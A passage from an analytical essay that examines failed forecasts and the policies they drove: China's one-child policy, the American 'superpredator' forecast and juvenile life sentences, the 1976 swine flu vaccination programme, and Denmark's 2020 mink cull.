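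The evidence on the ratio of boys to girls is thinner. Hot Air's *China rethinking one-child policy?* (2010) quotes a press report, based on a Chinese newspaper, that Yicheng had 106 boys per 100 girls at birth, which is about the natural ratio, compared with 118 nationally. A county this size has around 3,000 births a year, so chance could move one year's figure by about seven points either way, which is less than the twelve-point gap. Other places that tried a two-child rule also had more balanced ratios than their provinces. China Daily (2013) reports that Enshi had 110 boys per 100 girls among children aged one to four in 2010, compared with 124 in surrounding Hubei. However, many people in Enshi belong to ethnic minorities, so the rule may not be the reason.

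The two-child trial in Yicheng is the best available test of the claim that no milder policy would work, and it counts against that claim. Couples there were still not free to choose how many children to have, and one county cannot show what would have happened in the whole country. China abandoned most of its other two-child trials within a few years and kept the national limit for another quarter of a century.

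### Four hundred million births

Chinese officials defended the policy by saying that it had prevented 400 million births. The number came from a study that the birth planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. Its researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998, where the projected rate was still 28 births per 1,000 people. The gap between projected and actual births came to 338 million. A minister rounded the total up to 400 million in 2006 and attributed all of it to birth control since 1970. By 2009 officials were counting from 1980 without changing the number, so the one-child policy got credit for the 1970s too.

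Whyte and colleagues called the claim "entirely bogus". They noted that birth rates fell almost everywhere after 1970, and compared China with 16 countries that had started at a similar level, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea. The average birth rate in those countries had fallen to 22 per 1,000 people by 1998. China's economy grew faster than theirs, so its birth rate would probably have fallen further without compulsion. Whyte and colleagues did not calculate how many births the policy had prevented.

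The demographer Goodkind used their 16 countries to calculate that China would have had 520 million more people by 2015 if its fertility had followed the countries' average since 1970. He attributed about 400 million of these to the one-child period and the rest to the campaign of the 1970s. With Vietnam as the comparison, the total for both periods was 360 million. He preferred Vietnam as a single-country comparison because it was also a Communist country with a Confucian heritage, and had a two-child policy with much lighter penalties. The comparison with India gave 940 million, but he considered this too high because Indians had less schooling.

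A policy can keep reducing births long after it has stopped changing anyone's behaviour, because people who are never born never have children. Much of Goodkind's total comes from this effect. By 2012, more than half of the missing births in his projection were missing because the would-be mothers had never been born. Whyte and colleagues had made the same point about the campaign of the 1970s, which left fewer women to become mothers 20 years later.

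Wang, Cai and colleagues disputed how he divided the total. They showed that fertility would have had to jump from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980 for the one-child period to account for 400 million. They also objected that he compared the one-child policy with no birth control at all, when the realistic alternative was to continue the existing limits. They doubted that Vietnam was a good match, since income per person in China was more than three times as high by 2015. Thailand's fertility followed nearly the same path as China's without coercion.

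In *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, Goodkind (2019) replied that fertility would have rebounded to about 4 children per woman. He reasoned that couples whom the state had stopped from having children in the 1970s would have had them later, and that farmers would have wanted more children once they no longer had a collective to support them in old age. Some rebound is plausible, but a rise of more than one child per woman has almost no precedent and would have required the government to drop the two-child limits it had spent a decade enforcing.

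The study Goodkind was criticizing, by Stuart Gietel-Basten and colleagues, had reached almost the opposite result. It compared China with a weighted mix of other countries and found no statistically significant effect of the one-child policy. Goodkind pointed out that South Korea made up three-quarters of that mix. South Korea was industrializing about two decades ahead of China, and its fertility was falling unusually fast, so the comparison would hide much of any effect the policy had.

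Goodkind's best evidence is from the 1990s. Fertility fell from 2.2 in 1990 to below 1.6 in 2000, soon after the crackdown of 1991. China was then much poorer than other Asian countries had been when their fertility fell that low. He concludes that without the harsh penalties most mothers would have had two children, on average about half a child more than they did. If this is right, China would have had roughly 5 million more births a year for 25 years, or about 130 million in all. That is a third of the official figure, and it is still too high as a measure of the policy's effect, because rising incomes surely explain some of the difference.

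The dispute is therefore mostly about which policy is being judged. Compulsory birth control since 1970 probably reduced China's population by hundreds of millions. The one-child limit itself probably had a much smaller effect, preventing perhaps 100 million more births than the two-child plan that the government rejected would have.

### What repeal could not restore

In 1980 the Communist Party's leaders presented the policy as an emergency measure that would last about 30 years, but this promise was not binding. In 2004, after the 2000 census had shown fertility well below replacement, a group that included nearly all of China's leading demographers proposed phasing the policy out. The birth planning commission would have had little reason to exist if it had accepted the census figures. According to Wang, Cai and colleagues, it rejected them and warned that births might rebound.

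The feared rebound in births was a second confident forecast that soon proved wrong. In 2013 the government allowed couples to have a second child if either partner was an only child. About 11 million couples qualified, but ThinkAdvisor's *China's One-Child Policy* (2014) reports that only 700,000 had applied by the following August. Qin and Wang cite one 2014 estimate that letting every couple have two children would lead to almost 20 million extra births in the first year. The government made that change in January 2016, and official figures show that births rose by one to two million, then fell steeply. It raised the limit to three children in 2021, and births continued to fall.

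China recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, fewer than half as many as in 2016, and 11.31 million deaths. Its population fell for the fourth year in a row, to about 1.405 billion. In 2019 the United Nations projected that China would have 1.065 billion people in 2100, but it lowered that figure to 767 million in 2022 and 633 million in 2024. This 40% reduction came mainly from lower assumptions about fertility, which Song had held fixed for a century in his projections. Under the 2024 projection, China will have fewer people than his "optimal" 700 million before the century ends.

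Demographers call this momentum. In the 1980s it favoured growth, because so many young women were reaching childbearing age that births stayed high even though each had few children. Now it works against growth. About 3.8 million girls were born in 2025. Even if each grew up to have two children, about twice the present rate, China would have fewer than 8 million births a year in the 2050s. Paying parents to have more babies cannot replace the 30-year-olds who would be working and raising families today if their parents had been allowed to have them in the 1990s.

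The shortage of women is equally permanent. Almond, Li and Zhang (2018) report in *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* that the number of boys born per 100 girls rose from 106 in 1978 to 120 in 2000. It was still 119 in 2010, which meant about 500,000 more boys a year than the natural ratio would produce. Many of these men will never find a wife in China, whatever the birth rules are now.

It is uncertain how much of this imbalance the policy caused. *Estimating the Effect of the One-Child Policy on the Sex Ratio Imbalance* (Li, Yi and Zhang, 2011) compared the Han majority with ethnic minorities, who were exempt, and attributed about 94% of the increase in the 1980s to the policy. Almond and colleagues point instead to land reform, which reached the villages at about the same time and gave families more income and more reason to want a son. South Korea, which had no birth limit, also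 had a serious shortage of girls in the 1990s. A preference for sons and access to ultrasound were enough to cause sex selection, but a family allowed only one or two births had fewer chances to have a boy naturally, so the policy very probably made the imbalance worse.

The policy is less responsible for China's very low fertility today. South Korea and Taiwan never forced couples to stop at one child, yet their fertility rates are now around one child per woman or lower. High housing costs, long working hours and expensive schooling discourage people across East Asia from having children. Goodkind suggests that decades of enforcement also led Chinese couples to want only one child. That may be true, but it is hard to separate this effect from that of rising costs using surveys.

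China's population would therefore have eventually aged and begun to shrink even without the policy. The policy brought this forward and made the generation born in the 1990s and 2000s smaller, which leaves fewer workers to support the large generation born before 1980. The government has since abolished the fines and begun paying parents to have children. It cannot offer a comparable remedy to women whom officials forced to have abortions or sterilizations in 1983, and who are now too old to have the children they wanted.

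## The superpredator forecast and life sentences for children

In November 1995 John DiIulio, an American political scientist and then a professor at Princeton, forecast a wave of violence. He assumed that the share of boys who become serious criminals would stay constant, much as Song Jian's projection had held China's birth rate constant for a century. In *The Coming of the Super-Predators*, an essay for the Weekly Standard, DiIulio warned of "tens of thousands of severely morally impoverished juvenile super-predators" who would kill over a trivial insult, feared neither arrest nor prison, and had no concept of the future.

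Juvenile violence really had surged. *Trends in Juvenile Violence*, a 1996 report to the US Attorney General by the criminologist James Alan Fox, put the murder rate among 14- to 17-year-olds at 7.0 per 100,000 in 1985 and 19.1 in 1994. DiIulio wrote that between 1985 and 1992 the rate had risen by about 50% among white boys and over 300% among black boys, but Fox's table shows increases of 106% and 177%. DiIulio also expected 50% more black boys in this age group by 2005, while Fox expected 26% more. Both discrepancies made the danger look more concentrated among black boys than it was.

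### Six per cent of boys

DiIulio took his fixed share from a study of 10,000 Philadelphia boys born in 1945, in which 6% of the boys committed more than half of the group's serious crimes. The United States would have 500,000 more boys aged 14 to 17 by 2000, and he took 6% of that increase to predict at least 30,000 more "murderers, rapists, and muggers". In *My Black Crime Problem and Ours*, published in City Journal in spring 1996, he applied the same 6% to all males under 18. He calculated that 4.5 million more of them in 2010 than in 1990 would mean 270,000 more "young predators".

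He added that each generation of criminal boys was about three times as dangerous as the last, citing a comparison of Philadelphia boys born in 1945 with those born in 1958. He estimated that the country would need to lock up at least 150,000 juveniles, up from about 58,000 in 1991.

Fox calculated more carefully, holding the 1994 murder rates constant for each age, race and sex and applying them to a teenage population that would grow by 20%. At those rates, the number of teenage killers would rise from nearly 4,000 a year to almost 5,000 by 2005. But he thought the figure would probably be much higher because children's lives were getting worse. Time quoted him warning of a "bloodbath of teenage violence".

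Franklin Zimring, a law professor at Berkeley, disputed DiIulio's larger number in *Crying Wolf Over Teen Demons*, an August 1996 article for the Los Angeles Times. If 6% of all boys under 18 were superpredators, the country already had 1.9 million of them, almost twice the number of children referred to juvenile court in a year. Another 270,000 would add only 14%, which Zimring thought people would hardly notice. The calculation also counted toddlers, so more of the predicted superpredators would be under 6 than over 13, although children over 13 accounted for about 93% of juvenile arrests for violence.

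Zimring also objected to the 6% figure. The Philadelphia researchers had put boys in this group if they had five or more contacts with the police for any reason, and many had never been violent. Counting only teenagers, as DiIulio had in 1995, does not solve this problem. The United States had around 7 million boys aged 14 to 17 in the early 1990s, and 6% of them is about 420,000, roughly a hundred times Fox's estimate of the number of teenage killers.

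Fox's own report showed that assuming a constant rate was no safer. In the 1970s he had built a model that predicted violent crime largely from the number of young people, and it correctly anticipated a fall in the early 1980s. But after 1985 violence rose while the number of teenagers was still shrinking. The rate had nearly tripled in nine years and could change again, and such a change would matter far more than a 20% increase in the number of teenagers.

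### The wave that did not come

The population forecast was right. According to *The Rise and Fall of American Youth Violence* (2002), the Census Bureau had projected that the number of 10- to 17-year-olds might grow from 27 million in 1990 to 33 million in 2010. The 2010 census counted slightly more than 33 million.

The juvenile homicide rate fell from about 30 per 100,000 at its peak in 1993 to about 9.5 by 2000, where it levelled off, according to *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Fagan, Baskin and colleagues, 2012), a submission to the US Supreme Court by 46 researchers. These rates are higher than those in Fox's 1996 table, probably because his table counted only killers whom the police had identified. There were about 17 million teenagers aged 14 to 17 in 2005, so a rate of 9.5 means about 1,600 killers a year, a third of the number Fox had forecast. Juvenile arrests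 for violent crime fell by nearly half between 1994 and 2009.

The homicide rate had peaked two years before DiIulio's essay appeared. He knew that crime was falling overall, but argued that young people were an exception and that the worst was still to come.

He mistakenly attributed the surge to a new kind of child. Cook and Laub, who studied the epidemic of youth violence, distinguish "cohort" explanations, in which one generation is unusually violent, from "period" explanations, in which conditions at the time make many people more violent. If the cohort explanation were right, the dangerous generation would have stayed dangerous as it grew older. Fagan and colleagues describe a test of this using the rates at which black men born in 1969, 1974, 1977 and 1981 were murdered. Such rates closely track the rates at which the same groups kill. All four groups had high rates during the epidemic,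 and by 1998 all had returned to the earlier level.

Researchers mostly blame drug markets, gangs and guns for the rise in juvenile killings. Fox had reported that the number of juveniles killing with guns quadrupled after 1984, while the number killing with other weapons barely changed. We would expect this pattern if guns had made ordinary teenage fights deadlier. If the cause had been a generation without remorse, killings with other weapons, such as knives, should have increased too.

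### Did harsher punishment prevent it?

Zimring had predicted that the alarmists would say they were right if crime rose and credit their policies if it fell. So it matters whether the forecast was wrong or the policies it prompted kept it from coming true.

Fagan and colleagues present several comparisons that suggest harsher punishment did not cause the fall. Homicide fell no sooner or further in states with many juveniles serving life without parole, which rules out any later hearing on release, than in states with few. Between 1997 and 2007 Texas locked up many more juveniles and California many fewer, yet their juvenile crime rates followed similar paths. Researchers had already studied two older laws in more depth. In 1978 New York began trying 13-year-olds as adults for murder. Researchers compared arrests there with arrests of 13- and 14-year-olds in Philadelphia and of slightly older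 New Yorkers, and found that the law had no effect on serious crime. A study of a similar law in Idaho also found no effect.

The brief was written to persuade a court, and comparing states' trends cannot rule out a small effect. But life without parole could not have reduced juvenile crime in the 1990s by keeping killers off the streets, because a 16-year-old convicted of murder in 1994 would have spent the rest of the decade in prison under almost any sentence. The harsher sentence could have worked only by deterring other teenagers, and DiIulio himself said in *The Crime Doctor Is In*, a May 1995 Los Angeles Times profile, that the new criminals "cannot be deterred". The prevention programmes that he and Fox recommended could not have caused the decline either, because it was already under way, so the forecast was wrong.

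### Laws older than the forecast

The forecast gets more blame for the harsh laws than the timing supports. Fagan and colleagues report that 48 states changed their laws on violent or serious juvenile offenders between 1992 and 1995. DiIulio was using the word "super-predator" by May 1995, but his essay came out on 27 November, too late to influence more than a few of these changes. The Justice Department's office for juvenile justice described a "pervasive trend" among legislatures in those years to crack down on juvenile crime.

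The crackdown continued after the essay. By 1997, 45 states had made it easier to try children in adult courts, and by 1999 most states required adult trials for certain serious crimes. Torbet and Szymanski (1998), in *State Legislative Responses to Violent Juvenile Crime*, emphasize the extensive media coverage of violent juvenile crime, especially killings with guns. The forecast gave politicians the word "superpredator" for an existing fear. Bob Dole used it in his 1996 presidential campaign, and members of Congress introduced a Violent Youth Predator Act, which did not pass.

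Children moved to adult court faced adult penalties. According to The Sentencing Project's *Juvenile Life Without Parole*, 28 states and the federal government had laws making life without parole mandatory, so for some murders a judge could not consider the defendant's age. Human Rights Watch's *The Rest of Their Lives* found that courts rarely gave children this sentence before 1980. Fifty entered prison with it in 1989, 152 in 1996 and 54 in 2003. *In the wake of Miller and Montgomery* (Bennett, Brydon and colleagues, 2024) dates the cases by the year of the crime instead and finds that they peaked at 222 in 1995.

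Many of the children who committed those crimes appeared in court after the forecast had become famous, but under laws that predated it. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International (2005) counted 2,225 people serving life without parole for crimes committed as children. An estimated 59% of them had no earlier convictions.

The forecast's influence is clearest in cases where judges had discretion over the sentence. Connecticut police arrested Keith Belcher in 1993, when he was 14, and a court later convicted him of sexually assaulting and robbing an elderly woman. The judge cited DiIulio's theory at the sentencing in January 1997, called Belcher a "charter member" of the superpredators, and gave him 60 years, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Connecticut Supreme Court Holds Sentence Based on Discredited Superpredator Myth Is Illegal* (2022). The Connecticut Supreme Court (2022) ordered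 a new sentencing because the judge had relied on the theory. Belcher was 43 by then (CT Mirror, 2022).

### A sentence longer than the forecast

Even if the forecast had been right, it would not have justified life without parole. DiIulio expected superpredators to commit crimes "for as long as their youthful energies hold out", which is a reason to confine a violent 16-year-old for perhaps 10 or 20 years. Justifying confinement until he dies would have required evidence that he would still be dangerous at 50, but Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that nearly all offenders eventually stop, most of them in early adulthood.

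Waiting to decide would also have done the public almost no harm. Under a life sentence with parole, the prisoner stays in prison while the state learns more, and after 20 years a board can examine him and refuse to release him if he still seems dangerous. By abolishing the hearing, legislatures gave up the chance to act on what the state learned later, and they got no extra protection during the years the forecast covered.

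Neither forecaster claimed that only harsh punishment would work. Fox asked for schools, recreation and job training, and suggested that a little prevention might do as much good as ten years in a cell. DiIulio's essay ended with the slogan "Build churches, not jails", but it also called for those 150,000 places in custody, which legislators could build without supporting churches.

### The retraction and the courts

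DiIulio told the New York Times in 2001 that he had changed his mind while praying at Mass on Palm Sunday 1996, and had tried to stop the theory from spreading. "Thank God we were wrong," he said (Becker, 2001, *As Ex-Theorist on Young 'Superpredators,' Bush Aide Has Regrets*). He still defended his data and denied responsibility for sending teenagers to prison. His account of the timing is hard to accept in full, because Palm Sunday fell on 31 March that year and on 3 July he was still warning Wall Street Journal readers about "the growing threat of juvenile super-predators". Belcher's judge relied on the theory six months later.

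In January 2012 DiIulio, Fox and Zimring signed the researchers' brief to the Supreme Court in Miller v. Alabama, which stated that the predictions had been baseless. In 2005 the Court had banned the death penalty for crimes committed under 18, and in 2010 it had banned life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone. In June 2012 it struck down mandatory life without parole for juveniles who had killed someone. The Court relied mainly on the immaturity of adolescents, so it is unclear how much the failed forecast influenced the decision.

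In Miller, the Court did not decide whether people already in prison could benefit from the ruling, and state courts disagreed. The Court held in Montgomery v. Louisiana (2016) that they could. Judges may still impose the sentence if they first consider the defendant's youth, and the Court ruled in Jones v. Mississippi (2021) that they need not make a separate finding that the child is beyond reform. Some states have extended protections to young adults. Massachusetts banned life without parole for anyone under 21 in 2024, and *How States Are Rethinking Life Without Parole For Youth* (Poggio, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Michigan's highest court struck down mandatory life without parole for people aged 20 and under.

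### Who has gone home

Bennett and colleagues traced everyone known to be affected by Miller. The groups in the table overlap.

| Position in January 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Sentenced as juveniles to life without parole before Miller | 2,904 |
| Resentenced | 2,539 |
| Still waiting for a new sentence | 279 |
| Released | 1,070 |
| Known to have died | 75 |
| Exonerated | 31 |

Resentencing often did not lead to release. For 62% of those resentenced, the new minimum was between 25 and 40 years, and for 18% it was 40 years or more. About 4% were sentenced to life again. Release rates varied widely by state. California had resentenced almost everyone but released only about one in seven, while Pennsylvania and Michigan had each released more than half.

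By January 2026, nearly 1,300 people had been released, according to Campaign for the Fair Sentencing of Youth's *A Decade After Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2026), and 28 states had banned the sentence. Allowing for deaths, roughly 1,500 of the original group remain in prison, and most of them can now hope for release. The same organization's *Sentencing Children to Life Without Parole* (2025) counted 412 people still serving life without parole for crimes committed as children, including those awaiting resentencing and fewer than 100 sentenced since Miller.

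The Campaign for the Fair Sentencing of Youth also cites a study of 174 released prisoners, two of whom (1.14%) reoffended. Judges and parole boards presumably released the safest prisoners first, so the rate for all such prisoners might be higher. Still, the study's rate is very low for people whom courts had judged too dangerous ever to release.

A court can shorten a prison sentence, but it cannot reverse a sterilization or an execution. Exoneration could help the 31 prisoners because they were still alive. But released prisoners had served more than 30 years on average, so someone imprisoned at 16 or 17 typically came out close to 50, past the usual age for starting a career or a family.

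Some were imprisoned long before anyone spoke of superpredators. Henry Montgomery, whose case allowed the others to seek release, waited five more years before leaving Louisiana's state penitentiary in November 2021, aged 75, after 57 years in prison. William Garrison had spent more than four decades in prison in Michigan for a crime he committed as a child. He died of Covid-19 in 2020, a few weeks before he was due to be released.

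## The 1976 swine flu vaccination and the 2020 Danish mink cull

In 1976 the United States tried to vaccinate its whole population against a flu that never spread. In 2020 Denmark killed all its farmed mink because health officials feared that a coronavirus variant from the animals would make the coming vaccines less effective. In both cases the danger seemed only months away, so officials had much less time to decide than forecasters of population or crime. The American government stopped its programme in an afternoon when a side effect appeared. The Danish government admitted within days that it had no legal authority for its order, but by then farmers were already killing their herds.

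### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One sick recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick men had an ordinary strain of flu, but on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four samples, including the dead man's. The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which the next health secretary commissioned from the two Harvard professors. It reports 13 soldiers sick with swine flu and one death, and cites blood tests suggesting that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Sencer and Millar put the number infected at more than 200.

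Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Many flu specialists also thought that pandemics came roughly every 11 years, a theory based largely on the dates 1946, 1957 and 1968. But investigators looked for the virus in the surrounding towns, in other Army camps and abroad, and found no other outbreak that had passed from person to person.

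CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March 1976. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number aloud. Over the next two weeks, the wording used to describe the risk became much stronger.

| Date in March 1976 | Who | How they described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most of the advisers, privately | A 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 | David Sencer, director of CDC, in a memo | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
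| 15 | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | "There is evidence there will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall" |
| 22 | Theodore Cooper, the senior health official, to President Ford | Probability unknown; at one point, "one to 99" |
| 24 | Ford, to the public | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic |

Mathews also told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. He had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that some advisers had privately given each question its own odds. An adviser who gave each a 2% chance would have put the chance of another pandemic like 1918 at 1 in 2,500.

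Ford invited a group of experts to the White House on 24 March to find out whether any of them disagreed. He asked for a show of hands, then offered to hear doubts in private. Nobody took up the offer, although one participant later regretted not telling him to wait for proof of a real threat. Many of the scientists thought Ford had already decided and that the meeting was staged. Ford took their silence for agreement and announced the programme that afternoon.

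### Making vaccine and giving it

In his memo, Sencer gave the government about two weeks to make a single decision on manufacture, planning and vaccination, which would together cost $134 million. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and had to order them soon, so they needed a quick decision on production. But the government did not have to decide in March whether to vaccinate people in the autumn. Neustadt and Fineberg consider the failure to separate these decisions one of the programme's main mistakes.

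On 10 March, one adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, asked what evidence, at what stage, would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of using it. According to a New York Times reporter in the room, nobody answered. Alexander believed that "you should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body", especially into 200 million bodies.

The day before, Sencer's staff had considered stockpiling the vaccine and rejected the idea. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to develop immunity, but flu makes people ill within days, and air travellers could carry it across the country before clinics were ready. Officials also feared being blamed if people died in a pandemic and the public learned that the government had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator".

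The argument about speed was serious but overstated. Leading sceptics in the states later said they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months if swine flu had reappeared. In 1968 a new flu virus reached the United States in September, and deaths peaked around the turn of the year. On that timeline, a two-month campaign beginning with the first outbreaks would have protected many people, though not everyone, before the worst weeks. Stockpiling the vaccine would therefore have caused some harm through delay, but CDC never estimated how much.

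Neustadt and Fineberg suggest an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, that would have started the vaccinations without another political decision. They also recommend that officials write down, before they begin, what evidence would make them change course and what they would then do. In 1977, the government's auditors similarly recommended formal reviews at set points.

Such reviews could have changed the programme several times in 1976. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and had stood beside Ford at the announcement, proposed a stockpile in May. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers from 1 July. By August nobody in the world had found a case for six months. Cooper listed cancellation among the options he sent to the White House in July, but rejected it. Neustadt and Fineberg observe that Ford had no grounds for changing his mind while the probability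 was still "unknown". Congress then agreed to take on the legal liability after a mysterious disease killed people at an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. Laboratory tests ruled it out before the final vote, but Congress still passed the liability law.

### Stopping in December

Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart disease died in Pittsburgh soon after getting their shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. The deaths were almost certainly a coincidence. About 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a flu shot. CDC had expected such deaths but had not warned the public about them, and the statistics came out days after the news reports.

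The link to Guillain-Barré syndrome was real. In November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient who had become paralysed after vaccination. The doctor had just heard about this possible side effect on a training cassette. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's immunization programme, phoned CDC, but the doctor he spoke to took no interest in a single case. Peterson found earlier reports in the medical literature and learned of three more cases within a week, one of them fatal. By 14 December CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, and 30 of these patients had been vaccinated in the month before they fell ill.

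CDC's experts advised on 13 December against stopping the vaccinations. Three days later they recommended a one-month suspension, because CDC had to measure a risk before it could tell people about it on the consent form. Sencer phoned Cooper at the White House, and Cooper spoke to Ford, who agreed.

By January 1977, CDC estimated that vaccinated people were 11 times as likely as unvaccinated people to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome. Their risk of developing it was about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it was about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, about 430 of the 45 million vaccinated people would have developed the syndrome, and about 22 would have died from it.

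Even a small chance of a pandemic could have justified that risk. The pandemic of 1957–58 killed roughly 70,000 Americans, or about 1 in 2,500. If the vaccine had halved the risk of dying in a similar pandemic, vaccination would have prevented more deaths than it caused at any probability above 1 in 400. The advisers' lowest private estimate was eight times that, so they were not wrong to take a small risk seriously in March. But storing the vaccine would have provided most of the same protection, and would have caused no paralysis unless the virus returned.

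Mathews's forecast that there would be an epidemic was wrong. The vaccinations cannot explain why the virus failed to spread, because it had disappeared from Fort Dix months before they began and four-fifths of Americans never had the shot. The private odds of 2% to 20% are consistent with the outcome, though one event is too few to judge their calibration.

The government could stop the programme but not undo all its effects. In December a CDC official blamed it for a 64% rise in measles cases, saying it had taken resources from other work. Sencer lost his job in February. Neustadt and Fineberg expected CDC's loss of credibility to last for years and make the public less willing to believe its next warning.

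### The infected mink

Denmark was the world's largest exporter of mink fur, with 15 to 17 million animals on about 1,000 farms. In June 2020 investigators found the coronavirus on a farm near Hjørring, in northern Denmark. One of the farm's breeders was related to an infected employee at a nearby nursing home that had a large outbreak. *Redegørelse for regeringens beslutningsgrundlag*, the Danish health ministry's account of the evidence, shows that officials first tried milder measures. They killed the early infected herds, restricted access to farms, required protective equipment and tested dead mink. In mid-July the outbreak seemed to be under control.

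The virus returned in August. Confirmed infections rose from 15 farms on 29 September to 48 a week later. On 1 October the government decided to kill every infected herd and every herd within 7.8 kilometres of one, but by early November more than 200 farms were infected. In the first half of October, half of the human samples that laboratories in North Jutland sequenced contained viruses that came from mink. *Preliminary report of an outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 in mink and mink farmers* (Larsen, Fonager and colleagues, 2021) links the farm outbreaks to wider spread in the community.

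Officials were especially worried about changes in the spike protein, the part of the virus that attaches to human cells. Most of the vaccines then in development trained the body to recognize this protein, so a virus whose spike had changed enough might escape them. One variant, cluster 5, had four such changes. Researchers found it on five farms and in 12 people. In a preliminary laboratory experiment, antibodies from several people who had recovered from Covid-19 worked less well against it.

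A week after the decision, Public Health England's *Interim Risk Assessment for Cluster 5 mink-variant SARS-CoV-2* (2020) reported 214 people infected with mink variants of any kind. *Detection of new SARS-CoV-2 variants related to mink* (2020), from the European Union's disease agency (ECDC), identified cluster 5 as the only variant of specific concern and called for further study.

The Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's institute for infectious diseases, issued its decisive risk assessment on 3 November, concluding that continued mink farming during the epidemic posed a significant risk to public health, including to the prospects for vaccination. But the environment and food ministry had asked only what would happen if farmers carried on "as normal" in 2021, and had told the institute to assess the risk without suggesting solutions. The assessment therefore supported the claims that the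 virus would keep spreading and could do great harm, but it did not examine whether anything milder than killing every mink would be enough.

### An order without a law

Ministers' papers for a meeting that evening contained two options: a "hibernation" scheme for mink breeding and a permanent ban. According to Akarinohon's *The Mink Case*, the summary page mentioned no problem with the legal authority for a cull. The next day, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced at a press conference that all mink in Denmark must die.

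Danish law allowed the authorities to kill infected herds and those near them, but not healthy mink in the rest of the country. The government tried to rush a new law through parliament but could not get the three-quarters majority it needed to skip the usual waiting periods. On 16 November it reached an agreement with its allied parties. The law came more than a month after the cull began, when hardly any mink were left. If the government had gone to parliament first, the normal procedure would have delayed the cull and given legislators several weeks to ask about alternatives.

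The agriculture minister, Mogens Jensen, resigned. A commission of inquiry published a 1,649-page report in June 2022 (KION, *Commission report blasts decision to cull all Denmark’s mink*). It found that Prime Minister Frederiksen's office had caused "gross misleading" of breeders and the public and "clearly illegal instructions to authorities" (Euronews, 2022). It also found that her own statements were grossly misleading but that she had not known they were (Nordsøposten). She apologized for the mistakes but stood by the cull, telling reporters that "a responsible government couldn't do anything else" (Courthouse News).

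### The bill and the vanished industry

In January 2021 the Danish government expected to pay more than 19 billion kroner, according to Levant News' *Denmark set to pay billions in compensation to mink industry*. By October 2024 the food and agriculture ministry cited an estimate of 29.5 billion (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, 2024). The figure in September 2025 was 29.0 billion kroner (about $4.5 billion), or between 1,700 and 1,900 kroner for each animal killed. About 17.3 billion of this compensates breeders and the businesses that depended on them for closing down. The rest covers other compensation and official work, including digging up and disposing of hastily buried mink. Officials had not decided most of the breeders' claims by early 2025, so the total may change.

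The ban on keeping mink was officially temporary and lapsed at the end of 2022. But the compensation rules, in the version issued by Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri (2025), cover earnings lost from 2021 to 2030 for breeders who closed permanently. Nordsøposten reports that about 99% of farmers did not intend to continue, leaving roughly a dozen who did.

Parliament could lift the ban on mink farming at no cost, but the industry did not recover, even after 29 billion kroner had been spent. The cull is not the only reason. Fur prices had been low for years, and many farmers probably found the compensation more attractive than starting again. Still, anyone who wanted to restart had to import breeding animals and manage without most of the feed suppliers and skilled workers the industry had supported.

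### Was the Danish forecast wrong?

The specific fear about cluster 5 turned out to be unfounded. Health officials found no new human case after September, and within weeks of the announcement the institute considered the variant probably extinct. The order to kill every mink came too late to have caused its disappearance. Denmark began vaccinating people in December, and the vaccines worked well. The variants that later made them less effective, such as Omicron, did not come from Danish mink.

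The broader forecast was that a new generation of mink in 2021 would catch the virus, pass it back to people and produce further dangerous variants. The cull left Denmark with no farmed mink that year, so this forecast could not be tested.

Other countries provide some evidence. FHI's *Vurdering av mink & Covid-19* (2020) describes how Norway, which had found no comparable outbreak, responded with closer monitoring and weekly reports from farms. The Netherlands killed infected herds and then brought forward a planned permanent ban on mink farming. American states quarantined infected farms and later vaccinated mink. Sweden, which had infections on some farms, banned breeding for 2021 but let farmers keep their breeding animals, and it allowed breeding again in 2022. No mink variant from these countries spread widely and defeated the vaccines.

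This counts against the cull, but less than it might seem, because Sweden and the United States had far fewer mink than Denmark, and every additional infected animal gives the virus more chances to mutate. In the winter of 2022–23, researchers on Polish farms also found mink carrying a heavily mutated descendant of a virus that had long disappeared from people. They found no sign that it had spread among humans, but the discovery showed that animals can carry a virus unnoticed for years, as the Danish institute had feared.

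The case for drastic action was strong. Five months of containment had failed, the virus was moving from mink to people, and no developer had yet reported results from a large final-stage trial showing that its vaccine worked. A variant that escaped the vaccines could have spread around the world, and nobody could have reversed that. Losing a few billion dollars and an industry that made luxury coats was a small loss by comparison, and the cull caused no one permanent physical injury.

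The weakness of the case for the cull is that the authorities had never properly tried milder measures. Under the early-warning system, farms sent in swabs only every three weeks, so officials often discovered infections late. In September, more than half of the people connected with infected farms were either untested or tested too rarely to catch most infections. The claim that containment could not work therefore rested partly on containment that had been carried out badly. In 2022 the institute judged that the risk from restarting the industry was limited in practice, although Eurogroup for Animals' *Report concludes public health still at risk from mink farms in Denmark* (2022) emphasizes that some risk remained. Most Danes had immunity by then, so the institute's later judgement does not show that it was wrong in 2020.

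### Splitting each decision

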